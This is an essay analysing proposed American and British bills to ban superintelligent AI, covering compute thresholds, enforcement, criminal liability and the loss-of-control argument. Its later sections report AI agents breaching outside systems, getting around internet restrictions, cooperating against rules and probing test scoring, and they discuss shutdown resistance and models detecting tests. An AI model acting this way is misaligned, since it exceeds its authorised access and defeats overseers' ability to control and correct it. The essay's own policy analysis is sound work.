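The ban on fine-tuning would also be much harder to enforce than the ban on large training runs. A small company that fine-tuned Llama 3.1 405B on 10 million tokens of legal documents would use about 2.4 × 10^19 operations, roughly a 400,000th of the threshold. It would still be modifying a covered system, because Meta used more than 10^25 operations to train the original model. Thousands of people could do this on rented machines, and records of large clusters would not reveal it.

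They could legally fine-tune DeepSeek-V3 instead, because it is below the threshold. DeepSeek reported that V3 did better than Llama 3.1 405B on most of the tests it used, so the pause would treat two models of similar ability very differently. This may well be tolerable in a temporary measure, since any threshold would produce odd cases. It would be a more serious problem if the pause lasted for years, which could happen if a president who disliked the law prolonged the pause by refusing to staff the new department.

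The Standard reports that the secretary of the department would adjust the threshold every year. A secretary might end the pause early by raising the threshold above the computing power of any planned model, unless Congress limited the size or direction of the changes.

### Stopping the data centers

Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, a New York Democrat, had proposed a simpler limit in March 2026. Their moratorium would stop companies from building or upgrading AI data centers until Congress enacts a law that "safeguards the public from the dangers of artificial intelligence" (U.S. Senate, 2026). The bill would also restrict exports of advanced chips to countries without comparable protections.

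Inspectors could enforce the moratorium by checking building sites, without counting operations or testing models. But at the rate used above, a cluster of 100,000 H100s, which companies already had in 2024, can do 10^25 operations in about three days and 10^27 in about 290 days. The moratorium would slow the growth of training runs over several years, but it wouldn't prevent a company from training a much larger model than GPT-4 next month.

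The moratorium would also restrict AI work unrelated to superintelligence, because data centers run existing models as well as training new ones. The sponsors probably see this as an advantage, since their concerns go well beyond loss of control. The findings in *AI Data Center Moratorium*, from Bernie Sanders's Senate office, include a report that Amazon plans to replace at least 600,000 warehouse workers with robots.

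The sponsors' evidence of industry support is weaker. Their press release, *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, cites Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic as open to slowing down. But it also records that both men made this conditional on other countries doing the same, and a moratorium on American data centers would not meet that condition. The export controls might slow some foreign developers, but not those that already have chips or can make their own.

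### How a fixed limit erodes

Developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computation. DeepSeek-V3, released 21 months after GPT-4, matched or beat GPT-4's original scores on common tests of knowledge, mathematics and programming with about a sixth of the training compute. That is a reduction of a little under threefold a year.

If efficiency improves by a factor of g each year, an ability that takes C₀ operations today will take

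$$C(t) = \frac{C_0}{g^{\,t}}$$

operations after t years. The table applies this to an ability that takes 10^25 operations today, and assumes that chips become no faster or cheaper.

| Efficiency gain per year | Operations needed after two years | Time on 1,000 H100s | Rental cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10^25 | 289 days | $14 million |
| 2.5-fold | 1.6 × 10^24 | 46 days | $2.2 million |
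| Threefold | 1.1 × 10^24 | 32 days | $1.5 million |
| Sixfold | 2.8 × 10^23 | 8 days | $390,000 |

As training becomes more efficient, a cap of 10^25 operations would allow more capable models each year. If efficiency tripled every year, a developer that stayed just below the cap would after two years get as much from its training as 9 × 10^25 operations would give today. If efficiency grew sixfold every year, the equivalent would be 3.6 × 10^26 operations.

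The true rate is very uncertain. Epoch AI researchers estimated in 2024 that the compute needed for a given level of performance in language modelling halves about every eight months, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months, or a 1.8-fold to 5.3-fold reduction each year. The estimate is based on how well models predict text, and the compute needed for a dangerous skill such as hacking could fall faster or slower. The DeepSeek comparison may also overstate the saving, because newer models may learn from text that older models wrote and so benefit from compute that another company paid for.

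Training efficiency could also improve faster as AI takes over more AI research. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) reports a METR estimate from November that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as models had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research. The estimate covers overall improvement, not just training efficiency, but it is a reason not to assume that past rates will hold.

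One remedy is to lower the threshold each year, as the American bill would let the secretary do. To keep the limit on ability constant, the secretary would have to divide the threshold by that year's gain in efficiency, which nobody knows precisely. If the secretary assumed that efficiency tripled each year when it actually rose sixfold, the threshold would be four times too high after two years.

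A falling threshold also covers more people. Only a few companies can spend tens or hundreds of millions of dollars on one training run, and a regulator can get to know all of them. After three years of sixfold gains, the run in the table would cost about $64,000, which a university department or a small group of hobbyists could afford. Aguirre accepts this problem, noting that the compute needed for a given performance in image recognition has fallen 2.5-fold a year, and that if the same held for the most capable systems, a limit "would not be a useful one for very long". He argues that a cap would allow time for other rules. That is reasonable, but it makes compute a poor foundation for a permanent ban.

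### Getting more from a small training run

A training threshold also misses ability that a model gains after training. A model can do better on a hard problem if it reasons for longer, tries many solutions or uses better surrounding software, known as a harness. GPT-6 Astra, for example, got two different scores on ARC-AGI-3 when only the harness differed. A cap on the compute used to run models would limit some of these gains, such as those from very large numbers of attempts, but it would do little about better memory software, since Astra's higher-scoring run also cost less.

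Distillation can produce a capable model with relatively little computing power by having a large model write answers or explanations for a smaller one to learn from. Training a model with 8 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens takes about 4.8 × 10^23 operations, less than a twentieth of the American threshold, even if a far larger model wrote every token. The smaller model would usually be less capable than the larger one, but it could be much more capable than its own training compute suggests.

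A law could add the compute used to train the teacher model to the student's total. Aguirre's training cap covers all the compute "going into any AI model output", which is broad enough to include the teacher's. The rule would need a limit, because chatbot text is now so common online that nearly every new model learns from some of it. A sensible version would count the teacher's compute only if the developer deliberately used its outputs as a main source of training data. Prosecutors would then have to prove where the data came from, which is harder than counting chips.

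Developers can also spread a training run over several sites, which could make it harder to notice. A run over the cap would still be illegal, since the thresholds apply to the model's total compute. In 2024 Prime Intellect, an American start-up, used machines on three continents to train a model with 10 billion parameters on a trillion tokens. By the formula, that took 6 × 10^22 operations, less than a hundredth of the American threshold. Training a frontier model this way would be much harder because the sites would have to exchange far more data, so distributed training is a weaker objection to a cap than improving efficiency. The objection would become stronger if the threshold fell to the level of runs as small as Prime Intellect's.

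A chip register would help against this kind of evasion. Sellers would record who bought each advanced chip, and owners would report resales and large rentals, so a regulator could notice one customer renting a thousand chips in each of twenty places. A register would work less well against shell companies, smuggled chips and the many chips companies bought before it existed. It would also do nothing about a small training run made dangerous by better methods.

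To limit intelligence, a law needs some test of ability as well as a limit on computing power. The EU's AI Act lets the European Commission designate a model trained with fewer than 10^25 operations as a systemic risk because of its abilities, and lets a developer above that threshold argue that its model poses no such risk. Aguirre would combine his caps with licences and with strict liability, which makes a developer pay for harm even if it was not careless. The strictest liability would apply to systems that are at once highly capable, general and autonomous. A developer could avoid it by showing that its system was weak, narrow or passive.

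The Sanders–Casar bill also adds a test of ability, but a much blunter one. According to a Reason article critical of the bill, it would ban anyone from developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system with any of six precursor characteristics, including the capacity "to automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development. The ban would apply regardless of how much compute was used to train the model, so it would close the loophole for a small distilled model that was good at AI research.

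But it could also make the 10^25 threshold almost irrelevant. The sponsors said in their press release that today's models "can automate research to build smarter AI". A court would need stronger evidence than that, but if it found that they can, those models would be illegal to possess or deploy, even if their developers had released them before the pause. Casar's assurance about ChatGPT would then be wrong, unless Congress specified how much research a system must be able to automate before the ban applies.

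## Offences, inspections and penalties

A compute limit works only if somebody has the power to inspect developers' plans, refuse permission and punish a company that goes ahead anyway. The American bill would give most of these powers to a new federal department that approves models one at a time. The British bill would depend more on criminal law and orders from the home secretary.

### The American department

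Under the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, developers would submit a plan to the Department of Artificial Intelligence before starting work on an advanced model and get final approval before releasing it to the public, Roll Call reports. The department could order a company to disconnect a dangerous system from the internet, modify it or disable it, according to Tom's Guide. It would also supervise the removal of dangerous abilities, such as subverting shutdown commands, and the destruction of any superintelligence.

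A model can do damage before its release. MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* reports that OpenAI was still testing the models that broke out in July, and that Anthropic's Claude models got into the real systems of three organisations from outside test environments. Final approval would have come too late in both cases. The department would have to rely on the development plan and on monitoring during training, and a plan isn't a reliable guide to what a model will be able to do. Officials could approve a training run in stages, with tests at each checkpoint, but the sponsors have not described this.

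Tom's Guide reports that "certain company decisionmakers", and individuals unconnected to a company, could get up to 20 years in prison for reckless violations. On that description, an engineer who followed instructions would probably not be liable for a reckless violation. Federal courts usually define criminal recklessness as ignoring a serious risk the person knew about, although Congress can define it differently.

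What the sponsors mean by a "corporate death penalty" is less clear. Before the bill was introduced, MeriTalk described it as forcing a company to dissolve, cancel its charter and permanently stop doing business. Tom's Guide describes the introduced bill as taking away a company's authorisation to operate and allowing the government to seize its intellectual property and other assets. For a start-up that only builds AI models, the two would have much the same effect. Google could survive losing permission to build frontier models, but dissolving the company would also end its search engine and email. Congress could authorise dissolution, since federal racketeering law already lets courts order it, but judges would probably hesitate to order it against a company of Google's size.

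### The comparison with nuclear weapons

Sanders and Casar describe the AI bill's 20-year maximum sentence as "similar to existing penalties related to unlawfully developing nuclear weapons". This is wrong for the main nuclear offence, which has a minimum sentence longer than 20 years. Under the Atomic Energy Act, anyone who knowingly takes part in developing an atomic weapon without authority faces 25 years to life in prison and a fine of up to $2 million.

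A related federal law does set a 20-year maximum, for helping a foreign terrorist power's nuclear weapons programme. The sponsors may have had this law in mind when they wrote "related to". Both nuclear offences require more than recklessness, so conviction would be easier under the AI bill, though the penalties would be lighter. The British bill is closer to the nuclear model, because developing a nuclear weapon already carries a maximum sentence of life in prison in the United Kingdom.

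### The British offences

ControlAI's May draft contains several offences, with different requirements for the defendant's state of mind.

| Offence | What prosecutors must show about the defendant | Maximum penalty for an individual |
|---|---|---|
| Developing a superintelligence, or facilitating its development | Intention or recklessness | Life in prison |
| Deploying or operating a superintelligence | Intention | Life in prison |
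| Pursuing an accelerant, such as automated AI research | Intention | Life in prison |
| Ignoring the prescribed precautions | No reasonable excuse | A fine set by regulations |
| Falsifying or hiding required information | Intention to conceal | Two years in prison |
| Disobeying an inspector, a notice or a direction | No reasonable excuse | Two years in prison |

For the three most serious offences, a court could fine a company up to £18 million or 10 percent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is greater. The Online Safety Act 2023 uses the same formula. The limit would be £18 million for any company with a turnover below £180 million, which includes most start-ups. A laboratory with a turnover of £10 billion could pay up to £1 billion, plus about £1.4 million for each day it continued the offence.

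After a conviction, the court would also have to order the forfeiture of relevant model weights, training data, code, research records and hardware, and then their destruction unless investigators needed them. Destroying the weights makes sense because otherwise someone could run the model again. The draft makes no exception for rented hardware, so a court might have to destroy a cloud company's chips because a customer had misused them. Parliament could let the owner keep the chips after they were wiped.

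The draft defines recklessness more broadly than most English criminal law does. Since the House of Lords decided *R v G* in 2003, defendants have usually counted as reckless only if they knew about the risk they took. Under clause 8, a developer can be reckless by failing to give the risk "due consideration", if a reasonable person with the same knowledge, expertise and resources would have acted differently. A developer who never thought about superintelligence could therefore get a life sentence.

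Clause 22 extends liability to any individual who is partly responsible for someone else's offence or takes part in activities that contribute to it. To escape conviction, they would have to show that they did not intend to take part in anything that might be an offence, could not reasonably have known that they were doing so, and took all reasonable steps to avoid it. A junior engineer might satisfy a jury on the first two points but struggle with the third. Judges would have to consider a defendant's seniority when passing sentence, but this would do little to reassure someone deciding whether to take the job. The American approach of focusing on decision-makers seems fairer, although it gives junior staff less reason to object.

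### Inspectors and orders

The home secretary could send inspectors without a warrant to any premises, except private homes, where somebody has duties under the precursor rules or where there are reasonable grounds to suspect a serious offence. Those duties could apply to anybody developing AI systems, a term the draft defines very loosely, so the home secretary could arguably have a very large number of ordinary businesses inspected without suspecting them of anything.

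Inspectors could copy records and demand access to a model. They could also test it without letting the developer watch, and forbid the developer from keeping the questions or detailed results. This deals well with one of the measurement problems, because a company can't train a model to pass or deliberately fail a test the company has never seen. It wouldn't stop a model from detecting a test.

A minister who was worried by the results could issue one of two orders. The first, a suspension notice, would stop an activity. The minister could issue it if they reasonably believed that the developer had broken the law or was likely to, and that continuing the activity created a material risk of contributing to a superintelligence. The second, an emergency direction, could be issued without any suspected breach if a listed skill had reached, or was approaching, a level that posed a material risk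 to national security.

The emergency power to issue directions has stricter limits than the ordinary power to issue suspension notices. A direction lasts at most six months, and the minister must set out the evidence for it, consider milder measures and give Parliament reasons for any renewal. A suspension notice must state its grounds and duration, but the draft sets no maximum duration. A minister who wanted to avoid questions in Parliament might allege a likely breach and issue a suspension notice instead. Applying the six-month limit to both would remove that incentive.

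### A model that turns out better than forecast

Suppose a laboratory plans a training run of 5 × 10^25 operations. Its researchers forecast that the new model will complete a simulated network attack in 2 of 10 attempts, the same as its predecessor. Halfway through training, a checkpoint succeeds in 6 of 10. The research director puts this down to luck and continues. The finished model succeeds in all 10 and also outperforms the laboratory's specialists in most subjects tested.

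If the laboratory were in California and the American pause were still in force, the training run would be illegal because of its size, and prosecutors would not need to prove anything about the model's abilities.

If the pause had ended and the department had approved the plan, starting the run would be legal. The laboratory would break the ban when the model met the statutory definition of superintelligence, perhaps weeks before anyone tested it. To convict the director, prosecutors would have to prove that the model met the definition and that the director knew of a substantial risk that it would. The checkpoint result is weak evidence of this knowledge, because it concerns hacking, while the comparison test requires superiority in most domains. The approved plan would also help the defence.

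After the final tests, a director who kept the model running would know roughly how capable it was and could no longer rely on the forecast. A director who reported the result and shut the model down seems unlikely to be convicted, but the department could still order the model's destruction. The sponsors have not said whether the company could lose its authorisation without proof that anyone was reckless.

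In London, prosecutors would first ask what the laboratory was trying to do. If it had designed the training to make the model materially better at hacking, the director would be guilty of the intentional offence from the first day, even if the model turned out useless. If the aim was to improve general programming, prosecutors would probably have to rely on recklessness.

If an expert considered the jump from 2 successes to 6 a material improvement, clause 8's presumption of substantial risk would apply, and prosecutors would have to show that a reasonable developer would have stopped or investigated. Two equally good models would produce a gap this large in the checkpoint's favour about 8 percent of the time, so the director's explanation was not absurd. But another 50 attempts would have cost little compared with the training run, and clause 8 requires the court to consider any failure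 to act on test results. A jury could reasonably convict the director for not repeating the test.

If the laboratory had ignored a rule about filtering hacking material out of the training data, and this was connected to the risk, the breach would establish recklessness unless there was evidence to the contrary. Clause 8 gives credit for extra precautions that prevent a superintelligence from developing, but not for those that manage the danger afterwards, so keeping the model on a disconnected computer would count for little, even though it might be the laboratory's most useful precaution.

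British prosecutors could win without proving that the finished model was a superintelligence, because recklessly facilitating one is enough. They could charge the company, the director and arguably the engineers who ran the training. The American case would be much harder to prove and would probably involve fewer defendants.

### Vagueness and the presumption of innocence

The Fifth Amendment's Due Process Clause bars Congress from passing criminal laws so vague that people can't tell what is illegal or that police and prosecutors can enforce them arbitrarily. In *Johnson v. United States* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down a sentencing rule that made judges imagine the typical version of a crime and estimate how dangerous it was. The American danger test is open to a similar objection because it also depends on hypothetical conditions.

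The Court also said in *Johnson* that it was not casting doubt on laws that apply a standard such as "substantial risk" to real conduct. Prosecutors would be applying the standard to a real model and real test results. They could also argue that the recklessness requirement protects people who make honest mistakes, and that a developer can ask the department before acting. The Court accepted both kinds of argument in *Hoffman Estates v. Flipside*, a 1982 case about a shop that sold drug paraphernalia. The objection is therefore strongest for a company whose conduct is borderline, before the department has issued its rules. A company whose conduct is clearly illegal would probably lose, since it usually can't complain that the law is unclear for others.

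British judges can't strike down an Act of Parliament. They can declare that it violates the European Convention on Human Rights, but the Act stays in force unless Parliament or ministers change it. The presumption of substantial risk in clause 8 is likely to be challenged, because the clause has no wording that lets a defendant rebut it and the Convention protects the presumption of innocence. Courts have sometimes interpreted such presumptions to require only that the defendant produce some evidence, after which prosecutors must prove the point in the usual way, and they might well do the same here.

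The inspection powers may also conflict with the right to a fair trial, because inspectors could demand explanations and the draft allows prosecutors to use the information. In *Saunders v United Kingdom* (1996), the European Court of Human Rights held that the prosecution had violated a businessman's right to a fair trial by using answers that inspectors had forced him to give. Parliament could fix this by barring prosecutors from using compelled answers against the person who gave them.

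### Code and research as speech

American courts have treated computer code as a form of speech, but with limited protection. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. A year later, in *Universal City Studios v. Corley*, another appeals court upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked DVDs, because the order was aimed at what the code did.

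The government could use the same argument for a ban on building or running a superintelligence. Model weights have a weaker claim to protection than source code, since people can't read billions of numbers to learn an idea. A research paper has a much stronger claim. If the department tried to stop a scientist from publishing a more efficient training method, it would need to overcome the courts' deep suspicion of censorship before publication. In 1979 the government obtained a court order to stop a magazine, *The Progressive*, from publishing an article about the hydrogen bomb, but it dropped the case when similar information appeared elsewhere.

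The British draft is riskier for researchers because "facilitate" has no stated exception for publishing. A paper that explained how to automate AI research might facilitate a superintelligence even if its author never trained a model. The Convention protects free expression but allows proportionate restrictions for national security, so a court would have to weigh the danger of each paper. An exemption for publishing general findings would make the law easier to defend, but it would allow some dangerous methods to be published.

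### How much power to give ministers

Most of the regulations that British ministers could make would become law unless Parliament voted to reject them. The Commons last rejected regulations made this way in 1979. The same procedure would apply to regulations setting out the precautions that developers must take, and failing to take those precautions can establish most of what prosecutors must prove for an offence that carries a life sentence. A home secretary could therefore make convictions much easier without Parliament voting to approve the change.

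The draft requires the minister to publish an assessment of the threats, the evidence for each precaution and the reasons for believing that it goes no further than necessary. The minister would have to review the assessment at least every six months. This is better than an unexplained rule, but a parliamentary vote would be a stronger check, and Parliament already votes before ministers add a new precursor skill.

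Congress sometimes lets officials decide some details of a crime. In *Touby v. United States* (1991), the Supreme Court allowed the attorney general to add a drug temporarily to the list of banned substances, because Congress had set out when and how to do it. Congress could give the new department similar authority over AI. The comparison fits a list of dangerous abilities better than a full definition of superintelligence, because a chemist can identify a drug much more reliably than an evaluator can identify a superintelligence.

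### Would people still report accidents?

Much of the sponsors' evidence that companies are losing control comes from the companies themselves. According to MeriTalk, OpenAI later acknowledged that its models had accessed four services in addition to Hugging Face, and Meta acknowledged that one of its models had hacked another company after someone misconfigured a test. A company would have a strong reason to keep such discoveries quiet if it faced dissolution and its executives faced 20 years in prison. In their public descriptions, the sponsors mention no protection for people who report such discoveries.

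The British draft would require the home secretary to create a self-reporting scheme for developers who had taken prescribed measures to avoid an offence. The scheme would reduce liability for people who helped to identify somebody else's crime before investigators contacted them. American aviation has had a comparable scheme for decades. Pilots can report their mistakes confidentially to NASA, and the Federal Aviation Administration waives penalties for most accidental violations if the pilot files within ten days.

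Whistleblowers would get a secure, anonymous channel, and retaliating against them would be a crime. But the draft gives them immunity only from prosecution "under this Part", which contains the enforcement rules. The offences of building a superintelligence and automating AI research are in earlier parts. On a literal reading, an engineer who reported a secret project could not be prosecuted for obstructing inspectors but could still face life in prison for working on the project.

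The Act would also take effect three months after royal assent, while ministers would have six months to create the two schemes. The new offences could therefore be in force for up to three months before anyone had a protected way to report them. Delaying the offences until the schemes were ready would solve this with little downside.

### Finding the offenders

A large training run is hard to hide. The 10,000 H100 chips that could reach 10^25 operations in about a month would draw roughly 14 megawatts with cooling, which is more than 10,000 American homes use. A hundred chips would be much easier to hide but would take about eight years to do the same computation. The British draft would require large chip suppliers to report their total capacity and their biggest customers. Every supplier would also have to report any suspicion that a customer was committing an offence, much as banks must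 report suspected money laundering.

These records would show where the chips were but not what they were used for. A company could run an illegal training job in a data center that it openly used to serve customers, and describe the job as routine. Inspectors would need to check logs and code, or use chips that record their own work, as Aguirre proposes. Staff may be a better source, since a frontier project needs many skilled people. Cappelletti reports that some employees of leading companies have already endorsed the American bill under their own names.

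Small projects would be harder to detect. Fine-tuning Llama 3.1 405B on 10 million tokens would take 16 H100s about an hour, which would not stand out on an electricity bill or in a supplier's records. If somebody did similar work on a small model at home, British inspectors could not enter the home, and the police would need enough evidence for a warrant. Most of these offenders would be caught only if they boasted about their work, sold it or used it to attack someone.

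Models that anyone can download are even harder to control. If a court agreed with Reason that the American bill covers AI already in use, the department could make a company switch off a model on its own servers, but it could not retrieve the copies on private computers. The department could tell hosting sites to remove the files, and the sites could recognise exact copies automatically. But changing a single weight would defeat a simple file match, so people determined to keep sharing the model would probably succeed.

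## The argument that superintelligence could not be controlled

The sponsors of both bills justify prison sentences and inspections mainly by arguing that people could not control a superintelligence. Their argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Companies may build superintelligence soon.
2. Nobody knows how to keep it under human control.
3. Losing control could be catastrophic and irreversible.
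4. Developers will not stop by themselves.
5. The law should therefore forbid superintelligence until somebody shows how to control it.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), make the most uncompromising version of this argument in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They argue that a superintelligence built with anything like today's methods would cause human extinction.

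Someone can doubt every premise of the case for a ban and still think the overall risk is far too high. As an illustration, suppose there is a 50 percent chance that somebody builds a superintelligence within ten years, a 50 percent chance that nobody can control it by then, and a 40 percent chance that losing control would destroy humanity. Multiplying the three gives a 10 percent chance of extinction.

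### How soon it might arrive

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a MIRI proposal, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues argue that a few more years of progress at the recent pace could take AI well beyond human level in nearly every field. In about five years, AI systems went from being unable to hold a conversation to solving hard exam questions. Progress could speed up further once AI systems can do AI research, because each generation would help build the next. Scher and colleagues think this could produce a substantially superhuman system within months or a few years. Yoshua Bengio, whom Hardin (2026) quotes in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, warns that AI could surpass most individuals at most cognitive tasks "within just a few years".

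Forecasts published in 2026 differ by decades. In May, The Decoder reported an estimate by Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. The website Metaculus collects predictions from its users. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed AI experts and "superforecasters", people whose past predictions were unusually accurate.

| Forecaster | Event | Forecast |
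|---|---|---|
| Jack Clark | AI builds its own successor with no human involvement | About 60% by the end of 2028 |
| Metaculus users | First general AI system | October 2032 |
| Superforecasters | AGI, assuming it arrives before 2100 | Median of 2047 |
| Experts | AGI, assuming it arrives before 2100 | Median of 2050 |

None of these forecasts is about superintelligence. But the Forecasting Research Institute counts a system as AGI only if it outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, while the comparison test in the Sanders–Casar bill requires superiority in only "most domains". A developer could therefore break the ban years before the institute's experts agreed that AGI existed.

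If the slower forecasts are right, Congress has time to wait for better definitions and tests, and a law passed now might lock in a bad definition. That objection is reasonable, but the slower forecasts are not very reassuring. The experts' median probability that AGI arrives before 2100 was 80 percent. Half of that falls before 2050, which implies roughly a 40 percent chance by then. The institute also says recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

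The arrival date of superintelligence matters more for some parts of the American bill than for others. A clear ban on superintelligence would have little effect on developers if the technology were 30 years away, since nobody would be able to break it. The pause would stop work on advanced models immediately, as would any broad rule against precursors. Sanders and Casar's case for the pause therefore depends much more on short timelines than their case for the ban does.

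### Why control might fail

Programmers write ordinary software line by line and can usually find the lines that cause a fault. AI developers instead run an automatic process that adjusts billions of weights until the model performs well. Scher and colleagues point out that nobody can reliably explain from the weights why a model made a particular choice, or edit the weights by hand to give it a chosen goal. Developers can reward good behaviour, but they can't check directly whether the model has learned the aim they intended or something else that produced the same behaviour in training.

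Yudkowsky and Soares compare training an AI system with evolution. Natural selection favoured people who ate energy-rich food, so people came to like sweet things. They later invented sweeteners that satisfy this taste but have no calories. An AI system might similarly pursue something that matched its developers' wishes during training but no longer does once the system has more options.

A mistaken goal becomes more dangerous as a system becomes more capable. Money, computers and freedom from interference help with almost any goal, so a system may have reason to acquire them. It would also have reason to prevent people from switching it off, because it couldn't finish its task if they did. Sobel uses this kind of reasoning in PoliticsHome to predict that a superintelligence built with today's methods "will resist shutdown, self-improve, and self-replicate", though he presents the prediction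 as fact.

Testing may not solve the problem. Developers can safely test a control method only on systems too weak to defeat it, but they would have to rely on it with a system strong enough to do so. A weaker system might behave well because it has good goals, or because misbehaving wouldn't work. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that developers would not find out which until it was too late to correct a mistake.

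The obvious objection is that engineers usually learn to control a technology by building it. Nobody in 1910 knew how to make a safe airliner, and a law banning airliners until somebody did would have prevented much of the experience that made them safe. If AI improves gradually, developers can find and fix the faults in each generation, then use what they learn, and perhaps the AI itself, to control the next one. On this view, it is unsurprising that nobody knows how to control a superintelligence, since nobody has worked with one.

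Yudkowsky and Soares would reply that aviation could learn from its crashes because it survived them. The disagreement is largely about what happens between today's models and superintelligence. Developers could learn a great deal if systems spend years capable enough to misbehave seriously but too weak to do permanent harm. Trial and error would be much less useful if that period is very short or if stronger systems fail in new ways.

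### The incidents of summer 2026

Several failures in 2026 were serious but survivable. METR investigated OpenAI's July breach and found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack on Hugging Face. Anthropic and Meta then disclosed that their own models had broken into systems during tests.

Sen. Bernie Sanders's office says OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta have all acknowledged that their AI escaped human control. That description fits OpenAI's case better than the others. According to Mondaq, Anthropic's disclosures suggest that its models could reach the internet because of a misunderstanding between the company and its testing partner, not because they tried to escape. Meta also blamed a mistake in setting up a test. The models still attacked real organisations once they had access, so the incidents show poor supervision and a failure to stay within the exercise, but not necessarily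 an attempt to escape.

Sanders's office also quotes some of the OpenAI agents' messages to one another, including "We should obey collective" and "Sacrifice rational." These alarming lines are a few from tens of thousands of messages, and language models learn to write from human text, which includes a lot of drama. The agents' actions are better evidence. They knowingly broke rules and cooperated without anyone telling them to, and OpenAI was slow to notice.

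It is much harder to draw conclusions about superintelligence. OpenAI had set the agents a hacking task, so they were already looking for things to attack. METR concluded that they seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the test was scored, a far smaller aim than seizing power. People also stopped them. A more capable system might understand its instructions better and cause fewer accidents of this kind, or it might hide its misbehaviour more successfully. Research by the UK's AI Security Institute, summarised by Mondaq, suggests that cheating could become harder to detect and more damaging as models improve.

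The incidents also test whether companies learn from their failures. OpenAI and Anthropic both reviewed their work and tightened security, as the optimists would expect. But on 20 September, two months after OpenAI discovered the July breach, an OpenAI agent in a training run got around restrictions on its internet access and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI noticed and stopped the run. According to Common Dreams, Sam Altman had said around the time of Sanders's announcement that "we have needed more time to catch up with safety, alignment, and security".

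All of this is good evidence that leading companies don't reliably control their current agents. That makes it hard to trust a company that says it will work out how to control a superintelligence in time, though it doesn't prove that nobody could.

### Whether a failure would be irreversible

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, spoke to an audience that included British MPs the day before Sobel presented his bill. According to Mynet's *Yapay zekâda işler ciddileşti! “Çernobil boyutunda felaket” uyarısı geldi*, a Turkish news report, he said there was a serious chance of a disaster on the scale of Chernobyl, such as coordinated sabotage of power grids or financial systems that killed millions of people. Russell called this the best case if governments left AI unregulated. In the worse case, people would permanently lose control and have no say in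 whether they survived.

The difference between those two outcomes is central to the argument for a ban. Scher and colleagues accept that humanity could probably survive mass unemployment, AI-assisted wars and new biological weapons, though all of these would be terrible. If a superintelligence took power, there might be nobody left to correct the mistake. It might kill people deliberately, to stop them from building a rival system, or as a side effect of using the world's resources for something else.

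Some experts give high probabilities of such an outcome. Bengio put the chance of catastrophe at 20 percent in 2023. Mondaq reports that Evan Hubinger, who works on aligning Anthropic's models with people's interests, wrote in September that he thinks there is a more than 10 percent chance that AI kills everyone within a decade. Scher and colleagues cite a 2023 survey of researchers at leading AI conferences in which 38 percent gave at least a 10 percent chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction. The survey question assumed that AI could already outperform people at every task.

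These probabilities are personal judgements, and the survey result also means that 62 percent of respondents put the chance below 10 percent. But Scher and colleagues are right that governments don't normally accept risks nearly this high. They write that regulators in the nuclear industry and elsewhere impose strict rules on risks that are hundreds of times less likely and would kill far fewer people.

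Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, dispute the assumptions behind these estimates in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They distinguish between what a system can do and how much power it has. A system that plans brilliantly can't do much with its plans if it has no access to money, factories or weapons. Hospitals, banks and armies adopt new technology slowly, particularly where mistakes are dangerous, and they would presumably want evidence that a system was reliable before giving it much authority. A system that interpreted its instructions in disastrous ways would probably fail at small jobs before anyone gave it an important one.

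Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that people can control a system without giving it perfect goals, by restricting its permissions, monitoring it, and building in ways to shut it down, as engineers already do with other complex machines. They want governments to focus on making society better able to withstand accidents and attacks. In their view, drastic measures to prevent superintelligence could make things worse if AI turns out to be an ordinary technology.

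The July incident is a problem for part of this argument, since OpenAI's agents gained access to Hugging Face's systems without anyone there granting it. Careful adoption by hospitals and banks gives little protection against a system that can break in. Companies may also hand over authority to AI faster than Narayanan and Kapoor expect, because human checks slow their work down.

Yudkowsky and Soares would add that a system with bad goals might do small jobs very well so that it is given larger ones. This is possible, but it makes their prediction harder to test, because good behaviour would then be weak evidence of safety.

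Narayanan and Kapoor give good reasons to doubt that a superintelligence would almost certainly kill everyone, but they do less to rule out a 10 percent risk. Ordinary controls would have to work at every company that had such a system, and a single failure might be enough if the system could copy itself elsewhere.

### Whether developers would stop

AI companies compete for customers, staff and investment, so a company that stops alone may fall behind. Scher and colleagues describe this as a collective action problem in which every developer might prefer that all of them stop, but each has a reason to continue while the others do. Elon Musk, who leads xAI, has indicated that he takes part because others would build superintelligence without him. According to Roll Call, Casar told reporters that letting companies make voluntary commitments based on their own tolerance for risk "is not how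 this works in any other industry".

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its 2023 pledge to pause if its models' capabilities outpaced its safeguards. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Sanders's office still quoted the pledge in September without mentioning the withdrawal, which would have supported the sponsors' case better than the pledge did.

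However, companies did stop some work in 2026. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company suspended the trial-and-error training that prepares its latest models for release for two weeks, and kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. After the September incident, it stopped training its most capable models altogether. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised limits in tests. Anthropic paused its riskier training environments for several weeks in the summer and later delayed work on its next model.

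These pauses delayed the companies and probably cost them a good deal of money. They also make one of the sponsors' claims look unfair. Sanders's office said on 3 September that none of the companies had taken "meaningful steps" to honour their promises to stop, but OpenAI had announced its two-week pause on 18 August.

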